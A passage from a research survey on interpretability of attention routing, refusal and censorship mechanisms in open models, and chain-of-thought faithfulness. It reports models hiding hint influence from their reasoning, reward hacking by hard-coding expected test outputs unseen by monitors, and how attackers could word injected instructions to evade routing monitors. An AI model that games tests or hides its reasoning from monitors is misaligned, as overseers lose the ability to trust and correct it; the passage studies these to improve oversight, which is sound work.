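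Lee and colleagues then swapped the order and object parts of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping either part moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swaps along random directions had a negligible effect. They also used the order and object directions to divide each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to the object and a remainder. In one example, the head partly favoured one wrong box because of its order and another because of its object, which would be easy to miss from the final attention weights alone.

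The method needs no trained autoencoder, but it can only find reasons that someone has thought to test, and it leaves part of the score unexplained. Lee and colleagues also trained small heads on artificial data with known features. The method recovered the number of dimensions when the head had room for all the features, but not when it had to represent them in overlapping directions.

### Are routing and content coupled, and does one head do one job?

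In one head, the QK and OV circuits are separate matrices, but training could still correlate them, so that certain information usually travels by certain routes. Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic with *multi-token transcoders*, which are trained replacements for an attention layer. Training determines both what information each transcoder feature moves and which mixture of the original heads' attention patterns moves it. If the two were independent, features learned without regard to movement should describe attention just as well.

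The jointly learned features looked somewhat cleaner on inspection, which Jermyn and colleagues treat as weak evidence. In a numerical comparison, the features learned without regard to movement did somewhat better when very few were active and the errors were large, but otherwise did about as well or substantially worse. Jermyn and colleagues compare these findings to results shared at a lab meeting, so the case for coupling remains tentative.

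*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) gives a reason not to assume that where a head reads is tightly coupled to what it reads. Its method searches for features that affect both the attention score and the output, but the paper warns that features that matter for one don't necessarily matter for the other. Luger and colleagues found a head where the two clearly differ. In a poem, the head matches "gleam" with the earlier rhyme "dream" and reads from the line break after "dream". The QK circuit makes the subtle match between sounds, while the OV circuit just copies the line break.

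Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that single heads are the wrong unit of analysis. When they limited each transcoder feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. In another test, one autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained separately.

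Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reached a similar result from the weights. They split each weight matrix of a small language model (67 million parameters, four layers) into simple pieces, and trained the split so that the model needs only a few pieces on any given text. In the layer they examined, every query and key piece spanned more than one head.

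One query piece and one key piece, both active on nearly every token, together make several heads read from the previous token. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this reading in all the heads that did it strongly, while removing other query pieces had almost no effect. These heads share a routing rule, but their OV circuits seem to collect mostly different information from the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues say the evidence for this difference is weak.

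Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the model only when a matching key piece responds to "it", "there" or "here" earlier in the text. The match is crude, so a verb sometimes reads from an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. A monitor that examined only the queries would also detect the piece on "he is", where it usually has no effect.

Luger and colleagues are more cautious about how far attention features spread over heads. They suspect that features do spread this way but know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They want to see a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. Reading from the previous token wouldn't qualify, because it is visible in one head. So there is good evidence that heads share parts of a computation, at least in a small model, but not yet that a whole behaviour is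 spread across heads in a large model.

### Routing weights in plain view

Perhaps routing would be easier to interpret if designers built models to display it. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable*, tested a design called *block attention residuals*, where each part of a layer takes a weighted mixture of earlier stages of the network instead of their plain sum. The weights come from a softmax over these stages rather than over words, and anyone can read them while the model runs.

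Javadov compared two models of 0.6 billion parameters on 200 simple look-up questions with four choices. The first was an ordinary model loaded into this design without training for it. A fixed formula set its routing weights, giving the current stage 84% on average whatever the question was. These weights look like routing data but contain no information about the input. Even so, the model depended on the current stage, and its accuracy fell from 56.0% to 30.5% without it.

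The second model had learned its weights in training. Javadov removed one source at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell.

| Part of the layer | Source | Average weight | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Token embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Attention | Latest finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 |
| Attention | Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 |
| Attention | Current stage | 0.338 | 2.44 |
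| Feed-forward | Token embedding | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Feed-forward | Latest finished block | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Feed-forward | Older blocks | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Feed-forward | Current stage | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward parts, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current stage but five times the effect. The latest finished block received about 9% of the weight and had no detectable effect. That block may still hold useful information, because removing a source shifts its weight to the others, which may be able to replace it. The study covers one trained model, which answered only 54% of the questions correctly. Still, even with the weights fully visible, Javadov had to intervene on them to find out which sources mattered.

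### Holding one side fixed

Contrary to the critic, two things don't need separate causes to be separable. Once a head has its attention weights and values, an experimenter can change either and hold the other fixed, whatever produced them. The banana experiment did this by editing only the queries. Kamath and colleagues did it on the Aunt Sally prompt by removing the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally" and leaving the values unchanged. The name could still be copied, but the model gave generic names for aunts instead.

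This reply has a limit even within one head. Take the three-source example again, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 10, −5 and 0. The donor's weights were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and its values were 2, 4 and 6. Copying only the donor's weights changes the output by −9, and copying only its values changes it by −3.2. Copying both changes it by just −2. Writing a and v for the original weights and values, and a′ and v′ for the donor's, the full change is

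Σ(a′ − a)v + Σa(v′ − v) + Σ(a′ − a)(v′ − v) = −9 − 3.2 + 10.2 = −2

The last term can't be assigned to routing or content alone. It is large because the donor gives more weight to B, where its value is higher, and less to A, where its value is lower. The effect of the donor's weights therefore depends on the order of the edits. They lower the output by 9 if they go in first, but raise it by 1.2 if the donor's values are already in place. We can determine what this head would have written if it had read elsewhere, provided we specify the values. Calculating the percentage of the change due to routing also requires a rule for dividing the joint term.

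An experimenter who edits content in an early layer can either let later attention heads recalculate their weights or freeze those weights. Recalculating gives the total effect of the edit, while freezing gives the effect along the existing routes. The difference between the two effects comes from changes in routing. He and Wu made a similar comparison when they restored the original queries in their workspace model.

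Ordinary language models are messier. On the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to change the answer. They suspect that a later head starts reading a source when an earlier one stops. Freezing the attention of the unedited heads cut the number of edits needed by more than half.

### What a monitor can and cannot assume

A monitor can record where a model read without identifying why. For example, it can record that an agent's attention heads read from an answer key, whatever the reason. An investigator can then block that route and see whether the agent's action changes. For some open models, tools can also suggest reasons for a read. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that list the pairs of query and key features behind an attention link.

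However, routing depends on the text being monitored. The model computes a web page's keys from the page's text, so an attacker who writes the page may be able to word a planted instruction to attract less attention. Developers should therefore test a routing monitor against attackers who know about it, as they would a monitor that reads content. A change of language or format may also alter what the heads respond to, so an alarm threshold set on English emails should be retested on German ones.

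The heads that read a source may not be the ones that chose it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* compared the heads it identified with a published ranking of "gaze heads", which attend to the part of an image that a model is describing. The top 100 gaze heads included 23 of the 32 heads that do the reading, but only 3 of the 18 that help set up the choice of what to read, about as many as expected by chance. They included none of the 16 that select the language of the answer. A monitor built on the gaze heads could track what the model looks at but would miss most of the heads that help determine where it looks next.

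## Can a model recognise something and still not act on it?

A model may read the right source, extract the right information and still behave as if it had found nothing. Researchers who study refusals call this a routing failure. They use "routing" for the link from recognition to behaviour, which determines, for example, whether a model that recognises a scam message replies to it differently. This report calls that link *behavioural routing* and uses "routing" alone for the choice of which sources to read.

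An attention head can be part of the link between what a model recognises and how it answers. Suppose a head reads from a word that earlier layers have marked as dangerous, and what it writes makes later heads push towards a refusal. Where that head reads then helps determine whether the recognition affects the answer. But the link can also run through feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and in that case it can't be seen in the attention weights.

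*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes a harmless case with both kinds of routing. After the experimenters inject a concept at one position in a text, the model can report that position. One set of heads mainly affects which position it names, and another set, the gate heads, affects whether it names one. When the experimenters replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model named a position less often. Supplying the other heads' outputs from an injected run did not fully restore the reports.

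### The same recognition, different answers

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, used political censorship to study behavioural routing in nine open-weight models from five labs. The prompts included questions about topics that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square killings, and matching questions about events elsewhere, such as the Kent State shootings. The labs had trained their models to respond differently, so Frank could compare what the models recognised with what they wrote.

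Linear probes distinguished the political prompts from the controls with up to 100% accuracy. That means little, because probes that separated food from technology also reached 100%, as did probes trained on shuffled labels. With a few dozen prompts and thousands of coordinates per state, a probe can nearly always find a rule that fits the labels. Frank then trained probes on all but one of the political topics and tested them on the one left out. These probes were right 87.5% to 100% of the time, so the models seem to represent political sensitivity in general.

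Human reviewers then coded 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. The categories overlap, so a row can add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Accurate | Government framing | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The held-out probes were at least 93.8% accurate in all four models, so their accuracy doesn't predict which kind of answer a model will write. Missing knowledge can't explain every case, because another model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 questions accurately in English but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong when asked in Chinese.

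To test whether recognition affects the answers, Frank removed the direction that separates political from control prompts in four models' internal states. The paper concludes that this restored accurate answers in three of them. The human-coded results are much weaker. In the panel that excludes Qwen3-8B, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. The models had already answered many of these questions accurately, so they had limited room to improve, but a change of two answers could easily be chance.

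Qwen3-8B reacted differently. It stopped refusing, but it named the wrong event in 39% of 96 answers (Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, for example) and gave the wrong date in another 20%. Only 1% were accurate. Frank infers that the direction in this model held knowledge about the topic as well as a signal to censor it, so removing the direction also damaged the content needed for the answer.

Frank sums up the results in a descriptive framework with three stages (detection, routing and output) and acknowledges that other internal arrangements could produce the same observations.

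### Does Yi detect without censoring?

Frank's main example of detection without behavioural routing is Yi-1.5-9B. Probes detect political content in Yi, but the model refused no political questions in English and 6.2% in Chinese. Frank concludes that Yi's training never connected this recognition to a censorship policy.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. Yi is missing from the table of held-out probe results, and Frank's controls show that ordinary probe accuracy proves very little. Yi is also missing from the table that scores slant in the models' answers, so its low refusal rate doesn't rule out censorship by other means. Frank adds that Yi's political direction is nearly at right angles to its direction for harmful requests, but this is also true of Qwen3-8B, which does censor, so the angle can't show that the link is absent.

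GLM-4-9B is a better example. Its probes passed the held-out test, and human reviewers found that 88% of its answers in Chinese were accurate and none used the government's framing. But it refused 12%, so its recognition may still affect some answers.

### A gate and its amplifiers

If recognition and behaviour are separate, some part of the model has to connect them. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for that part in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In the proposed mechanism, a *gate* head in the middle layers helps start the push towards refusal, and later *amplifier* heads strengthen it.

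In Qwen3-8B, the signal that a question is politically sensitive forms at layers 15 and 16, and the gate is at layer 17. The gate attends mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts, but to punctuation on control prompts with the same wording. So the gate is involved in both routing and behavioural routing. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, so their attention maps alone give no reason to connect them with politics.

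The gate is also easy to miss in the output. Frank measured how strongly each head directly favours refusal words over an ordinary answer, and the gate ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads, contributing less than 1%. A head with a small direct effect can still matter because later heads respond to what it writes.

Frank's *interchange test* looks for such heads by swapping one head's activation between a sensitive prompt and its control. The score is the model's surprise (the average negative log-probability per token) at a short answer it had given to the control. With L for that surprise,

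necessity = [L(sensitive) − L(sensitive, head from control)] / [L(sensitive) − L(control)]

sufficiency = [L(control, head from sensitive) − L(control)] / [L(sensitive) − L(control)]

Suppose the surprise is 3 after the sensitive prompt and 1 after the control, a gap of 2. If replacing the head's activation on the sensitive prompt with its activation on the control lowers the surprise from 3 to 2.9, the head's necessity is 5% of the gap. If the reverse replacement raises the surprise from 1 to 1.06, its sufficiency is 3%. A gate should score above zero on both measures, while an amplifier should have some necessity but little sufficiency.

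Frank then removed each gate and checked whether the later heads still pushed the model towards refusal as strongly. The test used 120 pairs of prompts for each model.

| Model | Gate's necessity | Gate's sufficiency | Later heads that weakened without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

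The effects in Qwen3-8B are tiny but probably not noise, because none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the signs gave a joint score as high. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths.

The interpretation is less certain. The test answer comes from a question about a different subject, and even a model with no censorship would find an answer about the Berlin Wall unlikely after a question about Tiananmen, so a head that only carries the subject of the question could pass the interchange test. The removal experiment is better evidence because it measures the later heads' preference for refusal words, but its results don't fit the account perfectly. In every model, one later head favoured refusal more strongly after the gate was removed, and in Phi-4-mini that was the head Frank identifies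 as the top amplifier.

An automated classifier counted only 9 refusals by Qwen3-8B on the 120 political prompts, 8 of them about Tiananmen. Much of what Frank measured is therefore a slight internal push towards refusal on questions the model then answered.

Frank also reports ways to weaken refusal in Phi-4-mini, but changing the gate alone had no clear effect in a human-scored test. The gate seems to be one part of a wider process that includes feed-forward layers, which supplied about 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen3-8B.

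### Why single-head tests miss gates

The obvious way to find a gate is to disturb one head at a time and see which disturbance matters most. In Qwen3-8B, this method put an amplifier first and the gate sixth. It gets harder in larger models, where the strongest effect of any single head shrinks. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families:

| Family | Parameters | Largest effect of disturbing one head | Necessity in the interchange test |
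|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2B → 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B → 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen3 | 8B → 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B → 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% |

A likely reason is that larger models spread the work over more heads, so the others can compensate for the loss of one. Frank argues that interchange stays informative when the first method becomes less so. The figures partly support this: necessity fell less steeply in three families and rose in Qwen3. But interchange also changes one head at a time, and Frank ran it only on heads that other methods had already selected (ten of the 1,152 in Qwen3-8B), so it could not have found a gate that those methods missed.

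Frank examined twelve models from six labs, with up to 72 billion parameters, but ran the full set of tests on only the three small ones. For the other nine, Frank identified candidate gates but didn't check whether later heads depend on them. In Llama-3.3-70B, two ways of choosing candidates led to different heads, and the head with the higher necessity had slightly negative sufficiency. We therefore don't know whether large models have gates that single-head tests miss or have no comparable gates.

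Frank is the sole author of both refusal papers, and the second builds on the first, so they don't amount to independent confirmation.

### A count that goes wrong late

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) studies a similar gap in a task unrelated to refusal. The prompt lists the word "apple" ten times and asks how many times it appears. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Two larger Qwen models answer correctly.

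Attention to the list looked much the same for ten apples as for nine apples and a banana, and it did not concentrate on a few words. A probe could recover the number of repetitions almost perfectly from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B onwards. Venkatesh concludes that the models have the right count but that a feed-forward layer 85% to 93% of the way through the network overwrites it.

The probe could have learned the length of the prompt instead of the count. Venkatesh trained each probe on 13 prompts that used the same template with 3 to 15 repetitions, so every extra "apple" also made the prompt longer. The model might represent that length without ever using it as a count. Varying the amount of text around the list would separate length from count.

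The case for overwriting is stronger in Llama-3.2-3B than in Llama-3.2-1B. Venkatesh translated the state at each layer into the number it most favoured. In the 3B model, that number was 10 just before the late feed-forward layer and 14 just after it. When Venkatesh replaced this layer's output with its average output on prompts that listed ten different words, the model gave the right count for lists of 8, 9 and 11 apples and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15. The answers now rose with the length of the list, so usable information about the count must have reached that layer.

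In the 1B model, the favoured number before the late layer was 12 for every list from 8 to 15 apples, and the late layer changed it to 8. For the ten-apple list, the right answer was among the top five candidates but never ranked first. Cancelling the layer left the answer at 8 for that list and changed it to 16 for the lists of 12 and 15 apples. The layer helps produce the error, but nobody has shown that it is the only thing preventing the 1B model from counting correctly.

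The error also depends on the format. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars restored the right answer in Llama-3.2-3B. These separators didn't help the 1B model, but it counted correctly when the repeated item was the digit 1 or 0 instead of a word. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper gives conflicting results on whether commas help. An evaluator who tested only one format could reach the wrong conclusion about whether a model can count.

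The larger Qwen models miscount when a banana replaces the fifth apple. Qwen2.5-3B still answers 10, although in 10 of its 36 layers the banana gets two to four times as much attention as an average apple. Venkatesh takes this to mean that the model detects the banana but doesn't correct the count. The attention weights show only that the model gives the banana more attention.

### What an overseer can infer

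A probe that detects recognition can warn an overseer that a request is dangerous, but it can't predict how the model will respond. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip layers to save computation, 62 of 200 harmful requests ended in a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 had classified them as dangerous. Recognition still had some influence. When the researchers copied the state from a harmful request into a run on a harmless question about software vulnerabilities, the model began with something like a refusal but went on to explain how developers can fix the vulnerabilities.

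A model's written reasoning can also show that it recognised a problem but didn't act on it. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in reasoning, has a category for models that acknowledge they should refuse but then comply. Agents can also notice an injected instruction and still follow it. A monitor that detects recognition therefore has to trigger an action itself, such as stopping the agent, because the model may not act on what it has recognised.

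Only an intervention can show whether behaviour depends on what a probe detects, and a probe can help to choose what to change. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both their activity and their alignment with the truth probe, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% when they used alignment alone.

Refusal benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that they miss censorship when a model answers instead of refusing. Frank compared three generations of Qwen on 16 political questions in Chinese. An AI judge also scored how slanted the answers were, from 1 (neutral) to 5.

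| Model | Released | Refusals | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 each | 5.00 |

The refusal rate rose before it fell, so an auditor who tested only the oldest and newest models would have seen one refusal from the oldest and none from the newest, and might have concluded that neither censors much. Frank later found signs of an internal change too. In a 24-prompt comparison, the strongest head's direct contribution to refusal peaked in Qwen3-8B and fell sharply in Qwen3.5.

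These comparisons are small, and the slant scores are only a rough ranking. On another set of answers, the same judge marked 43 as evasive, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14. In a survey of 46 models, Frank also found that short tests can be unreliable. With 8 questions, Kimi-K2 seemed to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more than comparable foreign ones, but with 32 questions the gap was 9 points.

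*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that when a model starts refusing fewer harmful requests, it may have stopped recognising the harm, or it may still recognise the harm but no longer refuse in response. In the first case, developers may need more or better safety training data. In the second, they need to repair the link between recognition and refusal. The paper tried to tell the two cases apart with a probe but withdrew that attempt as defective, and it reports only behavioural results.

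## Does an answer come from the written reasoning or straight from the prompt?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. In *chain-of-thought monitoring*, a person or a second model reads this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, note that developers increasingly treat monitoring as an important safety layer. Because the reasoning is in ordinary language, the monitor can read it without decoding the model's internal states. But monitoring relies on the answer depending on the reasoning. If a model settles on an answer first and then writes an argument for it, the argument may reveal nothing about where the answer came from.

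### Two routes to an answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt (P) to the answer (A). On the mediated route, P → C → A, the prompt affects the answer by affecting the chain of thought (C). On the direct route, P → A, it bypasses the chain of thought. An ordinary transformer allows both routes, because the answer tokens can attend to the prompt as well as to the reasoning. Suppose a model reads a loan application, writes three paragraphs about income and debts, and refuses the loan. While it writes the refusal, it can still read the applicant's postcode in the prompt, and the three paragraphs would look the same whether or not the postcode affected the refusal.

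The mediated route also carries more than the text a monitor reads. The model computes the cached keys and values of the reasoning tokens while attending to the whole prompt, so they can hold information that the words leave out. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied the states of single reasoning tokens into a run where the model had to answer an arithmetic question immediately. Some of these states led to the right answer even when the written reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

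Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built a direction for each question from the states of its reasoning tokens. They used both states that produced the right answer when copied into a run without written reasoning and states that did not, so they had to know the right answer in advance. Rotating the model's state towards this direction raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B without written reasoning from 46% to 85% across 25 tasks, compared with 69% when the model wrote out its reasoning. This shows that the states can be used to improve direct answers, but the model may not use them that way by itself.

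How much an answer depends on the states of the reasoning tokens varies from question to question. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) reports tests on school maths problems that the model had answered correctly. Some answers depended strongly on these states, some only partly, and some no more than in the control tests.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers add an influence themselves. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint that favours one option. The hint counts as influential only if the model switches to the hinted option. A classifier then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The study covered 498 questions, 12 models and 6 types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs.

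The results of such experiments depend heavily on the model and the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three small models with three hints: a remark that a Stanford professor favours an option, metadata that gives an answer, and black squares that mark an answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, their reasoning acknowledged the hint at most 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues found that, on hard science questions, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%.

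These experiments detect only influences that someone thought to plant. Re-running an agent without one of its inputs applies the same idea to a whole task and has the same limit.

### Can reasoning be faithful if it omits the hint?

Many researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't list everything that affected a computation spread over many layers, so it may leave out the hint and still contain steps that the answer depended on.

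To test this, they measured the two routes separately. Let p(prompt, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it is given that prompt and chain of thought. "Hinted reasoning" is the chain of thought the model wrote after seeing the hint.

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

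Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. If adding the hint to the prompt raises that probability to 0.30 while the old reasoning stays in place, the direct effect is 0.20. If the new reasoning raises it from 0.10 to 0.25 without the hint in the prompt, the indirect effect is 0.15.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint. It was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect with the metadata hint, and smaller with the black squares. So the hint often influenced the answer partly through the reasoning. However, the judge model that decided whether a chain acknowledged the hint was inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of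 their other tests using only chains with no wording from the hint, and the findings held.

Their evidence for incompleteness is less convincing. They sampled many chains per question and estimated how often at least one chain in a group would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this rate reached almost 90% in groups of 16. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and larger groups hardly raised the rate for the other hints. But a model that acknowledges a hint in only 13% of its chains will do so at least once in 16 chains 89% of the time, and a monitor usually has only one chain to read.

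### How reasoning carries a hint it never mentions

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced the effect of an unmentioned hint through the reasoning sentence by sentence. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B exam questions with a note that a professor favoured a wrong option. They kept 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common, and for each question picked one chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first sentence of the chain and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

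The more of the chain the model was given, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. Since the new prompt didn't contain the hint, the model computed all its states without it, so the hint's influence must have come through the words of the chain.

Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. The hint slightly shifts many of the model's choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. A monitor reading a single chain of thought would struggle to notice that the model reconsidered less, and the chain may not contain any lies.

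The same seems to happen with bias in hiring. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a Black woman or a White man. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences in its reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

A hint that the reasoning doesn't mention can therefore influence the answer either directly or through the reasoning. Blocking the direct route would stop the answer tokens from reading the hint, but reasoning influenced by the hint would still lead to the hinted answer.

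### Measuring the direct route without a hint

Jia and colleagues wanted measures that don't require a new hint for every task. They check whether the reasoning is *sufficient* (it determines the answer), *complete* (the prompt adds nothing once the reasoning is known), and *necessary* (changing it changes the answer).

Completeness concerns the direct route, and they measure it in two ways. The first uses attention knockout to stop the answer from reading the prompt, and compares the model's answer probabilities with and without the block:

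direct effect = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The second measure leaves attention alone and uses gradients. For each token t, gₜ is how strongly the model's loss on the answer responds to a tiny change in that token's embedding:

prompt share = (sum of gₜ over the prompt) / (sum of gₜ over all tokens)

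A high share suggests that the answer relies on the prompt directly. The calculation holds the words of the reasoning fixed but lets the model's internal states at those words change, so it also counts the prompt's influence through those states. The knockout misses this influence because the reasoning tokens have already attended to the prompt.

They tested the measures on the two models from their hint experiment. Qwen3-8B scored higher for faithfulness on the sufficiency measure and the gradient measures, which agrees with how often it acknowledged the hint. The knockout measure of necessity ranked the models in the wrong order, and knockout measures were also unreliable when the model was nearly certain of its answer. The result is weak evidence for the gradient measures, because a useless measure would also rank two models correctly half the time.

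### Training models to use their reasoning

Jia and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-1B by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess. The guess was correct 75% of the time, and the model earned a reward for each correct answer, so it could score about 75% by copying the guess. Under standard training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its reasoning seldom contained the guessed number.

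They tried four changes to how training updates the model. The last column of the table comes from a second task, in which a larger Gemma model had to repair a faulty program and earned a reward for passing tests it could see.

| Training change | What it does during an update | Cheating more visible in the code task? |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | Stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt | Yes |
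| Gradient mask | Leaves attention unchanged but stops training from directly reinforcing it | No |
| CoT gradient | Lets only the reasoning tokens adjust the weights directly | Yes, most reliably |
| FACT | Disturbs the prompt's internal states so that relying on them pays less | Yes |

None of the changes closes the direct route in the finished model, which can still read the prompt when it answers.

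On the arithmetic task, all four changes made the guessed number appear in the reasoning much more often. That alone is weak evidence, because correct working also contains the number whenever the guess is right. A better test altered the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. After standard training, the guess in the prompt increasingly determined the answer. With the first three changes, the guess in the reasoning mattered about as much as the one in the prompt, or more, while FACT gave less consistent results. Only CoT gradient also made the model substantially more accurate when the guess was wrong.

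In the code task, every version of the model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. They passed almost all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After standard training, the table almost never appeared in the reasoning. With three of the changes, it appeared there much more often, so a monitor could have detected it.

CoT gradient also made shortcuts easier to see when the model had not met the hints in training. Qwen2.5-7B trained on ordinary maths problems and then received wrong hints in a test. It followed them about as often with CoT gradient as with standard training, but with CoT gradient, the hints it followed appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time.

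### Hiding the question from the answer

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, block the direct route from the instruction to the answer while the model is in use. The model reads the instruction and writes its reasoning normally. When it begins to answer, a mask stops every answer token from attending to the instruction, in every layer and head. They also train the model beforehand on examples where the instruction points to one answer and the reasoning to another, so that it learns to follow the reasoning.

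Only attention moves information between positions, so the mask provides a firm guarantee. Write z for the instruction and h for the internal states at the reasoning tokens. With the mask in place,

p(answer | z, h) = p(answer | h)

Once h is fixed, the instruction can't affect the answer. But the model computed h while it could still read the instruction, so h may contain a hint that doesn't appear in the words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mask doesn't remove this information.

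Their experiments also let the answer tokens read part of the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, the options stay readable because they show which letter stands for which option. If the options come after the question, the options' states may also carry information from it, as they did in Wu and Shomali's exam test. In true/false questions, the mask covers 80% of the question.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

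| Version | Accuracy | Answer changes when dots replace the reasoning | Answer changes when only the question changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% |
| Mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| Training and mask | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% |

The mask accounts for most of the improvement and doesn't reduce accuracy here. However, these two measures favour it almost by design. A model that can read neither the question nor the reasoning will often change its answer, and a new question can have little effect if the answer tokens can't read it.

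Results on true/false questions suggest that the reasoning states carry information about the question. When Wang and colleagues swapped the question but kept the words of the reasoning, 22.6% of the answers changed with no mask, and 65.0% changed with the whole question masked. Blind guessing between true and false would change at most about half the answers, so the new question probably still reached the answer through the states of later tokens. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the increase to the difficulty of judging a statement that the model can no longer see.

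An operator could close that route too by deleting the instruction and having the model answer from the text of its reasoning. The model would then have to recompute its states from the words. Wang and colleagues tried this on ARC-Easy, and accuracy was 93.8%, slightly below the 94.4% with the mask. They still prefer the mask, which did better on most of their faithfulness measures. Puzzlingly, changing the question still changed 20.2% of the answers after deletion. The measure must pick up something else, perhaps random sampling or changes to the options, so the 65.0% figure is also less certain.

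### Filler that cannot read the question

If a model's states can hold more information than its words, the model might do useful work while processing meaningless text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) placed *filler tokens*, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between a question and its answer, and told models to answer without reasoning. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8%. It also helped the model follow a second instruction, to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. The model obeyed in 44.5% of those cases with filler and 33.5% without.

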